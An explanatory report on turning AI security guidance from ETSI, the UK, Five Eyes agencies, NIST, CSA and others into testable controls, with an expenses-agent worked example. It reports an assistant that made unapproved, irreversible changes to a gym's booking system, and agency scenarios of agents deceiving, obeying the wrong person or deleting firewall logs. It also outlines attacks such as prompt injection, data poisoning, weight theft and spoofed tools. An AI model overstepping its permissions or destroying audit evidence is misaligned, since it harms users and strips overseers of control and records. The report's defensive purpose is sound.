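# How industry and academia turn AI security guidance into engineering measures

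## What does published AI security guidance ask for?

AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and their models against theft, tampering, manipulation and disruption. Since 2023, national cyber security agencies and standards bodies have published a growing body of guidance that recommends security practices but does not itself have the force of law. Companies, industry consortia and university researchers then have to turn the recommendations into settings, code, hardware and procedures. How much work this takes depends on how specific the recommendations are, and they are often broad.

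*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European Standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), contains a typical instruction. It requires developers to "put proportionate protections in place" where training data or model weights could be confidential. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

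An engineer given that sentence as a work order could not begin. ETSI does not specify what the defences should be proportionate to. A curious employee and a foreign intelligence service call for very different defences, and ETSI names neither. The weights of one model are also held in several places, including long-term storage, the memory of the machines that answer users, backups, and perhaps a researcher's test copy. The sentence does not distinguish between these places or define when the work is finished. None of the standard's provisions mention encryption, which many engineers would try first.

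ETSI's wording is vague because one text has to cover every kind of organisation that builds or runs AI, from a law firm with a downloaded model to the developer of a large commercial one. A fixed rule would be wrong for most of them, so ETSI leaves the decision to each firm. In a neighbouring provision, it tells operators of AI systems to choose their controls based on a range of considerations, including cost and their own tolerance for risk. Two firms could therefore reach opposite answers about the same model and both claim to comply.

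Most of what an AI developer has to defend is ordinary computing infrastructure, so ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cyber security. Developers also have to defend against attacks that exploit the way AI systems work. An attacker can plant corrupt examples in training data ("data poisoning") or infer private facts about that data from a model's answers ("model inversion"). An attacker can also steal a model's weights, or approximate the model without them by sending it many queries and studying the replies. Prompts need protection because changing a system's standing instructions changes its behaviour. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) also count logs as assets to protect, along with a developer's own assessments of its model's unsafe capabilities, which would help an attacker.

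AI agents, systems that take actions through tools such as email or a command line, add those actions to the list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small Australian case in which an AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. No attack was involved, but the Australian cyber security agency still treated the case as one for its security guidance. In 2023 the British centre and its partners had put tests for safety and fairness outside their scope, so "security" has come to cover more in three years, mainly because of agents.

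### The ladder from principle to test

Turning an instruction like ETSI's into a working defence takes several steps. A *principle* is a broad aim, such as the fifth in ETSI's standard, which is to identify, track and protect the assets. A *provision* is a single numbered requirement or recommendation under a principle, such as the sentence about proportionate protections. A *control* is a defined technical or organisational safeguard whose presence somebody can assess. For the weights, a firm might require that only named people and services can read the weight files and that the storage system records every read. The *engineering measure* is the specific code, configuration, hardware or procedure that carries out the control in one system. Here it could be an access policy that allows only two accounts into one storage location, with logging switched on. In the final step, the *test*, someone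 signs in with a third account, tries to download a file, and checks that the attempt failed and left a record.

Each step adds detail that the previous one left open. To turn the provision into a control, the firm had to form a threat model, a description of who might attack, by what means, and for what purpose. It also applied least privilege, the rule that each person, program or agent gets only the access its task needs. To turn the control into a measure, an engineer had to know where the files were.

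Part of a principle can also be lost when it is turned into a measure and a test. In the example, the test succeeds, yet a thief who steals the password of one of the two admitted accounts can read the weights without breaking any rule in the policy. A passed test is evidence that the measure works, but it is evidence that the principle is met only if the threat model was right and the other controls the provision calls for are also in place.

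Few publishers cover every level of detail. ETSI's standard goes no further than provisions, with worked examples in one companion document (TR 104 128) and a method for assessing conformance in another (TS 104 216). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) starts instead with a general catalogue of controls, which it is adapting to AI through sets of adjustments called control overlays. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, also records that, under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US departments and agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST left its earlier documents unaltered, so American guidance now has two names for the same systems.

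### From guidelines to a European Standard

The text of the European Standard can be traced back to the 2023 guidelines, which the UK National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with 21 other agencies. The signatories came from 18 countries, among them Chile, Nigeria, Japan and Israel, and the acknowledgements list 17 outside contributors, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) gives 27 November 2023 as the date of first publication.

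The agencies arranged their advice under 17 headings in four life-cycle areas: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. They describe a provider that already follows the advice, typically in sentences such as "You treat logs as sensitive data." The style is friendly, but it doesn't distinguish what a provider must do from what would merely be good, and there are no numbered items for checking compliance. Some of the advice is still concrete. The agencies tell providers to scan third-party models and weight files and to open them in isolation, because such files can run an attacker's code on the machine that loads them.

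Seven of the 13 principles in the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, repeat headings from the 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* almost word for word. Unlike the guidelines, the Code numbers every item and names the parties to whom nearly every principle primarily applies: developers, who create or adapt a model or system; system operators, who embed it in their infrastructure; and data custodians, who control permissions and the integrity of data. The Code also covers end-users and "affected entities", which it oddly defines as people and technologies not directly affected by AI systems. It adds a fifth phase, secure end of life, which deals with the disposal of models and data.

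Before publication, the government ran a public consultation from May to August 2024. It reports that 80% of respondents endorsed the plan and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures show that most people interested enough to respond approved. They don't measure how many firms intended to comply.

The government intended from the start to hand the Code to ETSI, which published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI then put it through the procedure for a full European Standard, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and adopted it as EN 304 223 on the final day. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as the first global one to set minimum security requirements for AI across the whole life cycle, and credits the two British texts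 as its foundation. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

That deadline applied to standards bodies, not companies. The procedure changed the text's status far more than its content. The British Code and the European Standard have the same 13 principles and 72 provisions, with only small differences in wording.

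The larger change came earlier, between the guidelines and the Code. The guidelines' advice to scan third-party models and open them in isolation did not become a provision of the Code. The Code instead sets a duty to follow "secure software supply chain processes" and a duty to assess the risk of external components. A firm could meet both by scanning every file it downloads or by filling in a form, so on this point the Code is less specific about engineering measures than the guidelines, although it is the more formal document.

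### What the standard contains

ETSI groups the 13 principles into five phases. Secure design has four, on awareness of threats, designing for security as well as performance, managing risks, and human responsibility. Secure development has five, on assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation, and testing. Deployment has one, on communication with end-users and affected entities. Maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring, and end of life has one, on disposal.

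The verbs matter as much as the topics. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation; ETSI bans "must" from its documents altogether, except in quotation. The British Code uses the same pair, with the explanation that "shall" indicates a requirement "for the voluntary Code". A company can therefore ignore the whole document without penalty under it, but it cannot skip a "shall" and still claim to follow it. Counting sub-provisions as provisions, the 72 divide like this:

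| Phase | Principles | "Shall" only | Both verbs | "Should" only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 15 | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| Secure development | 5–9 | 21 | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All phases | 13 | 45 | 4 | 23 | 72 |

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement. Fifty-seven cover the time before a system reaches its users, and the demands for the time afterwards are fewer and weaker. The principle on monitoring requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends that they analyse the logs, so an organisation can meet the requirement without reading them. Similarly, developers must test every release as part of a security assessment, but using independent testers is only recommended. The supply chain provisions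 are the strictest, as all six are requirements.

In the ETSI standard, "shall" provisions can be as vague as "should" provisions. Perhaps the most demanding sentence in the standard says that developers and operators shall ensure that AI systems are designed and built to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure, which is too broad for an engineer to confirm as done. One of the attacks it covers is prompt injection, in which text placed in a system's input makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. ETSI mentions this attack in the introduction as a reason why AI needs its own standard, but no provision names it or describes a defence against it. A few paragraphs later, ETSI concedes that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement to withstand attacks unless "withstand"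 means something like "withstand reasonably well", in which case the requirement again depends on what is proportionate.

Other requirements come close to a specification. For example, one requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of the model components they pass on. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and the smallest change to the file gives a different one. A programmer can implement this in an afternoon, and a tester can check it in a minute. The requirement still leaves some choices open. If the developer posts the hash on the server that holds the model, an intruder can replace both. A hash also doesn't show who made the file, which is presumably why the agencies had also mentioned digital signatures in 2023. The provision doesn't oblige the recipient to compare hashes either, though a more general requirement to authenticate assets covers this.

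Another requirement of this kind is that training data from non-public sources shall be present only in the training and development environments. A tester can look for copies elsewhere, and any copy found violates the requirement. Provisions like these are a minority in the standard and tend to deal with files and locations. Provisions about how a model behaves mostly state a desired result.

### Guidance for AI agents

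The newest major document has a narrower subject and many more recommendations. Six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published it on 1 May 2026. The Australian Cyber Security Centre released it in Australia as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The agencies sort the dangers of AI agents into five categories and illustrate each with a short scenario.

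The guidance covers privilege risks first. In its scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone misuses a trusted agent to do what they could not do directly. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent performed every action.

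Design and configuration risks exist before anything goes wrong. In one example, a system checks a customer-support agent's permissions at start-up and stores the result, so a component compromised later keeps the old approval. Behaviour risks include agents that take unwanted shortcuts to a goal, deceive, or obey the wrong person. In one scenario, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it deletes the logs and the evidence in them.

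Structural risks come from connections among agents. One agent treats another's hallucinated output as fact, repeated re-planning exhausts the system's resources, and a malicious tool enters unnoticed in the confusion. Accountability risks arise after a failure, such as a misdirected payment, when several agents each made part of the decision. The categories overlap (the patching agent is as much a privilege problem as a behaviour problem), and the agencies present them as interacting, so they work better as a checklist for designers than as a way of classifying incidents.

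The agencies recommend 108 practices against these dangers, grouped under the design, development, deployment and operation of agents. They add 14 for research and future threats, and an appendix with 18 prerequisites from ordinary cyber security that an organisation should have in place before it uses agents. The recommendations fall on every step of the ladder. "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy" is at most a principle. The advice to put agents in enclaves without write access to logs is nearly a configuration, and it would have stopped the patching agent in the scenario. So would the recommendation to hold every request to delete logs until a human approves it.

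Some of the concrete items still need an engineer's judgement. For example, the agencies recommend mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates, for all calls between agents and services. They give its purpose as non-repudiation, which means that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. But mutual TLS leaves no lasting proof of what was sent, which requires signing the messages themselves. The agencies do ask for signed commands, but in a different part of the document and without a cross-reference. A team that implemented only mutual TLS would have a sound security measure but would not achieve non-repudiation.

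The agencies give little help with prioritizing the 108 items. They do not separate "shall" from "should" or rank the practices by effect or cost, though they mark which parts mainly concern developers, vendors or operators. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in a summary on Mondaq that the guidance lacks the force of law but may influence what regulators expect. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that guidance of this kind will shape legal duties of care.

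Testing, the last step, is weak for agents. A tester can confirm that a service refuses an unknown certificate or that an agent cannot write to a log, but it is harder to confirm that the agent will resist a cleverly worded email. The agencies write that current evaluation methods may react to trivial changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions, and that the resulting gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Their firmest advice therefore concerns where to use agents more than how to build them. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never with broad or unrestricted access. Yet they open by noting that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure.

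## How does a principle become a control that can be built and tested?

NIST has set out a method for getting from a known attack to a control that can be assessed. The method draws on the agency's Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for any kind of information system. A control overlay adapts that catalogue to one kind of system. According to NIST, overlay writers can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance for implementers, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank. In January 2026 the agency circulated an annotated outline of its first AI overlay, for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI (models that classify or forecast). The outline describes the method and includes 11 sample controls to show reviewers the intended level of detail (NIST, 2026).

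### From an attack to a control

The work starts with NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy that gives each kind of attack on machine learning a code. In one such attack, someone queries a deployed model until its answers reveal parts of its training data. The overlay includes controls from the catalogue that would prevent or detect this, such as SC-07(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". SC is the system and communications protection family, and (10) marks an enhancement, or addition, to the base control SC-07, which protects a system's boundary.

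The next step is to work out which controls the organisation should already have. A companion publication, SP 800-53B, lists baseline sets of controls for systems where a security failure would cause low, moderate or high damage. NIST assumes that anyone using the overlay runs a security programme and has put the moderate baseline in place. That baseline includes the base control on boundaries but not SC-07(10), so the overlay has to add SC-07(10).

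This step doesn't always remove baseline controls. Five of the 11 sample controls belong to the moderate baseline, and NIST still lists them because AI changes how an organisation should apply them. But NIST assumes that ordinary security measures are already in place, so it doesn't explain them. A start-up without a security programme would therefore get advice on protecting its model but none on the underlying measures. NIST has asked reviewers about this assumption and plans to revisit it.

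In the last step, tailoring, the writers adapt each control to AI. They can change the control's wording, set a parameter (a blank in the catalogue text, such as how often to do something), or add to its accompanying discussion. New wording changes what an organisation has to do, while discussion only explains it. In NIST's summary of the 11 samples, every control gets new discussion, one gets a parameter, and none gets new wording. So far the overlay adds requirements mainly by selecting six controls from outside the baseline. An assessor who read only the control text of the five inside it would find almost nothing new.

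NIST will also tailor the controls to two uses, a system that predicts equipment failures from sensor readings and orders repairs, and one that screens job applicants' CVs. The difference matters for security because strangers supply the CVs and can write them to mislead the model. The 11 sample entries don't yet distinguish between the two uses. Another 48 controls are candidates, including protection of stored information and automatic voltage controls.

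### Three sample entries

NIST's entry for AC-06, the control on least privilege, covers services, AI agents and the automated pipelines that train models, as well as people. It suggests that organisations consider giving each pipeline, each service that runs the model and each monitoring agent its own identity, and restrict each account to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. If the training pipeline and the customer-facing service share an account, an intruder who breaks into the service can also tamper with the training data. If the accounts are separate, the intruder would need a second break-in to reach that data.

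The organisation still has to decide which datasets each account needs, who may approve an exception, and when to withdraw unused access. NIST notes only that access needs will change over the life cycle. The advice also only asks firms to "consider" separate identities, so a firm that thinks about them and decides against them has followed it.

RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, is the only sample with a parameter, the scan frequency, which the catalogue leaves each organisation to set. NIST proposes scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". This is an improvement, because an assessor can find deployments and model changes in a log. But each organisation must still set the interval for regular scans, and NIST doesn't define a significant change. A firm that retrains a fraud model every night on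 the day's transactions could call every retraining significant, or none.

SC-07(10) is harder to implement. Engineers would normally use tools that look for unusual transfers out of the network, but an attacker who extracts training data through queries doesn't cause any. Each answer is legitimate traffic, and the leak exists only in the accumulated answers. NIST recognises that a deployed model can leak data through ordinary use, and suggests testing for places where an attacker could feed in data that makes extraction easier. How often to test may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. NIST doesn't specify how much a model may reveal, so testers have no threshold for a pass or a fail.

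The same entry contains an assumption that exfiltration may matter less during training, when ordinary IT methods may be enough to prevent it. That is reasonable for a firm fine-tuning a maintenance model, but much less so for the developer of a large model, whose weights are worth stealing before release. That developer's situation is closer to the one in an overlay for SL5, the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for model weights.

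### A late schedule

According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the agency began the overlay project in response to workshop feedback and wanted guidelines that focus on implementation. When it published the concept paper on 14 August 2025, NIST hoped to release a first draft early in US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. By January 2026 it had postponed the draft until April to June 2026.

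The plan in the NIST outline has five volumes:

| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and methodology |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Security controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly and in groups |

The new date applied to the overview and the predictive AI volume. On 2 December 2026, five months after that quarter ended, the project page listed no public draft of either. Its latest news was the renaming of COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October, and its latest technical document was still the January outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources".

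Agents come last in the publication order, although the Five Eyes agencies consider them extremely hard to validate. This is awkward for anyone who needs help now. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* describes the concept paper's modest example of an agent, an office assistant that does jobs such as creating calendar entries. In the developers' volume, NIST intends to connect the SP 800-53 controls to its existing advice on secure software development for generative AI, so that developers can build on processes they already have. None of this will be compulsory, and organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

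### The British guide

The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to explain how an organisation might meet the provisions of its own Code of Practice, and officials reviewed each version. For each provision, his *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* names the threat, gives example measures and points to further reading, including the threat lists of industry groups.

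Most of the examples have versions for four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot on another company's model, one that trains an open model further to detect fraud, one that develops a large model and sells access to it, and a small team that develops an open-access language model, perhaps for legal work. The differences make it easier to see what "proportionate" could mean. To meet the requirement for an audit trail, Sotiropoulos has the chatbot firm keep every version of the chatbot's standing instructions and record which documents the chatbot retrieved, while the fraud team tracks versions of its models and datasets. For critical systems with compliance duties, he recommends storage that doesn't allow log entries to be changed once they are written.

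What Sotiropoulos expects also depends on the organisation's size. He expects the chatbot firm to work through a formal risk management framework, and the small team to write down on a wiki page how it assesses risk. He also sets a range for "regularly", from continuous or daily action where risk is high to quarterly or annual action where it is low. The same threat can be rated differently in different contexts. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that a chatbot will read, and Sotiropoulos rates this as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low one for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. The low rating holds only if outsiders can't get text into the internal documents, which may not be true of a firm that files its incoming mail there.

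The guide is uneven. Many entries for the third and fourth organisations do little more than refer back to an earlier example. For the broad provision that AI systems shall withstand adversarial attacks, Sotiropoulos sensibly recommends threat modelling and specific test cases for each control, but he doesn't supply the test cases. He also leaves out how to verify conformity, on the grounds that standards bodies have a separate process for it.

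The British guide stresses that other solutions can also meet the provisions. A firm can point to the guide to show that its measure is reasonable, but an assessor can't use it to show that a different measure falls short. NIST's controls are stronger on this point because an assessor can check a measure against each control's fixed text, though the British examples are closer to what an engineer would do. The government intended the guide as material for a companion to ETSI's standard, and that companion, TR 104 128, also has a clause for each provision.

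### Least privilege for an expenses agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent that reads emailed receipts and files expense claims. The second principle in ETSI's standard is to design the AI system for security as well as functionality and performance. Under it, developers and operators must ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". The matching control is AC-06, with NIST's extension to AI agents. Neither NIST nor Sotiropoulos gives actual permissions or a test for such an agent, so the permissions, figures and test that follow are illustrative.

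How much the provision limits an agent's permissions depends on how the company defines the agent's "functionality". If the company describes the job as "handling staff email and expenses", the provision allows almost any permission. A more useful description lists the actions: read a receipt, create a claim, attach the receipt, and submit the claim to a manager. Each permission then has to support one of these actions.

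The company also needs a threat model. Anyone can send an employee an email, and its text could instruct the agent to forward confidential messages or invent a claim. The engineer should assume that such an attack will sometimes work and ask what the agent's account could then do. Sotiropoulos similarly recommends that teams building chatbots with access to other systems list the integrations and their permissions, ask a security specialist what harm they could cause, and examine what happens if the chatbot uses them in the wrong order or for unintended purposes.

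The exercise might produce these permissions:

| System | The agent can | The agent cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read messages in a separate receipts mailbox | Read the employee's main inbox; send, forward or delete messages |
| Expenses | Create and submit claims of up to £200 for one employee | Approve claims; change bank details; see colleagues' claims |
| Network | Connect to the email and expenses services | Connect to any other address |
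| Sign-in | Use its own identity, with a credential that lasts an hour | Use an expired credential |

The agent has a separate mailbox because an email service may grant access to a whole mailbox but not to a single folder. The engineer could write a small program that sits between the agent and the main inbox and passes on only the receipts, but someone would have to maintain it. With a separate address, employees have to forward each receipt themselves. Some will complain, and the company may then decide that access to the main inbox is "required for functionality" after all.

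The tester checks the control without involving the model. She uses the agent's credential on the machine that runs the agent and tries every action in the table. The test passes if the services refuse every action in the right-hand column, record each refusal under the agent's identity, and carry out every action in the middle column. The last condition is needed because an account with no permissions would meet the other two.

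Asking the agent to forward a confidential email would be a different test. If it declined, the tester would learn only that the model had resisted one wording on one occasion, whereas the email service refuses the request however the attacker words it. Following the pattern of RA-05, the company should repeat the test at deployment, after every change to the agent, its tools or its permissions, and at a regular interval that it chooses itself, such as once a month.

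Even a perfect result leaves a gap, because filing claims is the agent's job and an attacker who sends in a forged receipt for £150 needs no forbidden permission. The £200 limit applies to each claim, not the total, so 50 forged receipts could cost the company up to £10,000 if managers approve them without looking. A monthly cap would reduce the loss, but the company would have to add it as another control with its own test.

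### Rules that a program can evaluate

A company could run the permission test automatically every night, but automating the assessment of a whole system is harder. When the overlays are final, NIST plans to release them in several data formats through an online reference tool. Software will then be able to read the controls but not decide whether a system meets them. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) of the University of Southampton try to automate part of that decision in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*. They use ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems and mitigations for them.

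Their procedure begins with a person, who inspects named files and scores each control from 0 to 3. For access control, 0 means none, 1 basic authentication, 2 permissions by role or scope, and 3 least privilege together with multi-factor authentication. The program takes over from there. Huang and colleagues link each ATLAS mitigation to mandatory controls, which nothing can replace, and to compensating controls, any one of which will do. The strength of the mitigation is the lower of two numbers:

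strength = min(weakest mandatory score, strongest compensating score)

KServe, an open-source program for running models, scored 2 for access control, 1 for rate limiting and 0 for abuse detection. If a mitigation required access control and either of the other two, its strength would be min(2, max(1, 0)) = 1.

The program then rates how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3. For every technique, Huang and colleagues divide the mitigations into core and optional. If any core mitigation has a strength of 0, feasibility is 3, the worst value. It is 0 only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and every optional one has at least 2. In the KServe illustration, a core mitigation with a strength of 1 would put feasibility at 2 or higher.

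They also used a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check 302 statements about the rules. Some of these state that raising a control's score can never make an attack more feasible. The solver found no counterexample for any combination of scores. This check is an advantage over a spreadsheet of risk ratings, where errors in the rules can go unnoticed. It proves that the rules are consistent, but not that a system with high scores would resist an attack.

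Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source projects and 54 attack techniques. They assessed 15 of their 62 controls because public code repositories normally contain evidence for only some of them. Much of the rest, such as supplier reviews and incident exercises, takes place out of public view. They treated controls they couldn't observe as missing, which avoids undeserved credit but probably makes the projects look weaker than they are.

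The researchers first modeled a hypothetical improvement by giving the top score to seven or eight controls in each project. The sum of the ratings fell by between 7% and 18%, but in every project at least one technique stayed at the worst level. They then added an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic code scan to copies of KServe and vLLM, another program for running models. In each copy, one technique out of 54 moved down by one level. The small effect is plausible, since such general measures do little against attacks that exploit a missing access control or rate limit.

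The human scores are less repeatable than the program's. A second assessor scored the 15 controls for both KServe and vLLM from the same files, and the two assessors agreed on 60% of the 30 scores. For KServe, they agreed on seven of the 15. Most of the other scores differed by one level, but one assessor gave KServe's vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other gave it a 2, so they disagreed about whether it took place. Huang and colleagues attribute such cases to practices that a project documents without evidence that it enforces them.

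People also choose which controls to link to each mitigation. When Huang and colleagues treated every linked control as mandatory, all five projects got the worst rating for every technique, and the hypothetical improvement made no difference. When they let any linked control substitute for the others, the improvement looked larger than under their original rules. They recommend keeping these choices in a signed and versioned policy file, which at least lets an auditor see them.

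Some requirements don't fit such rules. The evidence for incident response is a document in the repository, which shows that somebody wrote a plan but not that the staff could carry it out. The rules also don't account for attackers who adapt to a defence, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. For the expenses agent, a program could compare the live permissions with the approved table every night and raise an alarm at any difference, but it couldn't check whether the agent needs access to the main inbox or whether managers read the claims they approve.

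## Which firms, universities and joint bodies do this work?

A company that builds an agent like the one for expenses can base its threat model and controls on catalogues that other organisations publish. Government agencies write most of the broad principles. Technology companies, industry consortia and non-profit organisations produce most of the more detailed catalogues, while university researchers supply much of the knowledge about attacks. Some catalogues give engineers much more help than others in building a working measure.

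### Catalogues of attacks

MITRE's ATLAS, the basis of Huang and colleagues' scoring program, contained more than 80 attack techniques by mid-2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025). The coalition is an industry consortium whose contributors work for companies such as Google, IBM and Anthropic. It also reviewed the work of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security specialists. OWASP lists the ten most serious risks for applications built on large language models, and another ten for agents. The coalition likes the first list because developers can act on it immediately, but finds it too narrow for firms that use other kinds of AI and hard to fit into a large organisation's risk management.

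Cisco, which sells network equipment and security products, has published a much longer catalogue, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. One subtechnique is spoofing a trusted agent or tool. In the report's example, an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's database tool but with a higher priority. Agents that try to query the database then call the attacker's tool and hand over the data. A tester can turn this entry into a test by registering a harmless duplicate and checking which tool the agent calls.

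Chang and colleagues cover attacks better than remedies. They want to link every attack objective to controls that prevent, detect or correct the attack, but their first version does so only partially. They also list each technique under a single objective, although many techniques serve several. For example, they list prompt injection between agents under goal hijacking, though they note that it can also help an attacker steal data or gain privileges. A firm that tested only the techniques listed under data theft would not test for it.

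### Catalogues of controls

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) includes 24 controls in six groups, covering data, infrastructure, models, applications, assurance and governance. For most controls, Google's *Controls* names the risks addressed and whether the creators of a model, the firms that use it, or both can implement the control. Most entries are a single sentence. To protect weights, among other things, Google recommends minimising internal access to models in storage and in use. This is more specific than ETSI's "proportionate protections", but a firm still has to decide who needs access. Google's entry on validating inputs, a control against prompt injection, advises firms to block or restrict hostile queries but does not explain how to recognise them.

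The entry on agent permissions is longer and more demanding. Google treats least privilege as the upper limit on an agent's permissions, and wants them to narrow further according to each request and its context. The expenses agent, for example, might be able to create a claim only while it is handling a receipt the employee has forwarded. Google suggests a reference monitor, a program that checks every attempted action against a set of rules. This would be stricter than the fixed table of permissions in the earlier example, but also harder to test, because whether an action is allowed changes with each request.

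RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* arranges controls by the phase in which a firm needs them. Of its 15 families of controls, 11 apply in all four phases: design, development, deployment and operation. Others begin later, such as the monitoring of a running system, which starts at deployment. RAND also ranks the controls in each phase by how much risk they could remove, which the Five Eyes agencies didn't do for their practices. It computed the ranking from a weighted sum of threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research organisation. The ranking depends on which threats and weights RAND chose, and RAND hasn't tested it against actual break-ins, so RAND seems right to offer it as a starting point.

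### What a user of the AI Controls Matrix receives

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that began with cloud security, goes into more detail than Google. It released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix in June 2026. According to Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, the matrix includes a spreadsheet of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, a questionnaire with 320 questions, advice for auditors, and comparisons with five other frameworks. The spreadsheet has only four more objectives than the previous version. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying assessment and audit material as at least as important as the extra controls.

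The Cloud Security Alliance also writes separate implementation guidelines for five roles: model providers, application providers, orchestrated service providers (which run the layer between models and applications), cloud providers and customers. The roles matter most in the model security domain, which has 13 controls. The table compares the advice on five of those controls in *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026).

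| Control | Model provider | Application provider |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning model files (MDS-02) | Scan after training or fine-tuning | Scan on acquisition, before deployment, and when a model changes hands |
| Documentation (MDS-04) | Describe the model under 12 headings | Document any guardrails or filters |
| Hardening against attack (MDS-07) | Test against known attacks; possibly train on hostile examples | Not applicable |
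| Risks of open models (MDS-12) | Not applicable | Check the source, attack the model, and run it in isolation |
| Safe file formats (MDS-13) | Save models in a format such as SafeTensors | Check the format before loading |

This shows a firm which tasks are its own. For safe file formats, the model provider has to save the model in one, and the application developer has to refuse any other format. But many firms have more than one role. The fraud team in Sotiropoulos's guide, which trains an open model further, would probably need both documents, because the CSA counts firms that develop fine-tuned models as model providers. In its advice for application providers, the CSA says hardening doesn't apply to them because it requires access to the weights, but this team has that access.

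Some of the advice is the same for every role. Both documents contain the same five recommendations on model signing (MDS-09). They cover when to verify a signature, how to link keys to their owners and what to record, but they do not tell model providers how to sign a model. The CSA also tells firms to compare hashes of their models at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands (MDS-08). With this check alone, a firm could run an altered model for months without noticing. It would notice much sooner if it also verified the signature every time it loaded the model, as MDS-09 requires.

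Bregkou reports that 210 of the 247 objectives in the CSA's catalogue have a full equivalent in a catalogue for AI cloud services from the BSI, Germany's information security agency. The number is 145 for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, 50 for the EU AI Act and 18 for NIST's two risk frameworks for AI. These figures show how much of the CSA's catalogue the other documents cover, not how much of those documents the CSA's catalogue covers, so a firm that implemented all 247 objectives couldn't conclude from them that it complied with the EU AI Act. Bregkou lists no comparison with ETSI's standard, so a firm that wants one has to draw up its own.

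The CSA is also writing an annex on catastrophic risks such as the loss of human oversight over an AI system. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, is supporting the work, which runs from June 2026 to December 2027, according to an announcement on Business Wire. A philanthropic sponsor makes sense because few buyers of security products would pay for advice on such scenarios.

### The CIS guides for models, agents and tool connections

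The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation, publishes 18 general security controls that many firms already use. On 20 April 2026 it released three companion guides that apply them to AI (Center for Internet Security, *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides*, 2026). The guides cover language models, AI agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Each guide goes through the 18 controls and explains how their safeguards apply. A firm that follows the CIS Controls can therefore extend them to AI without adopting another framework.

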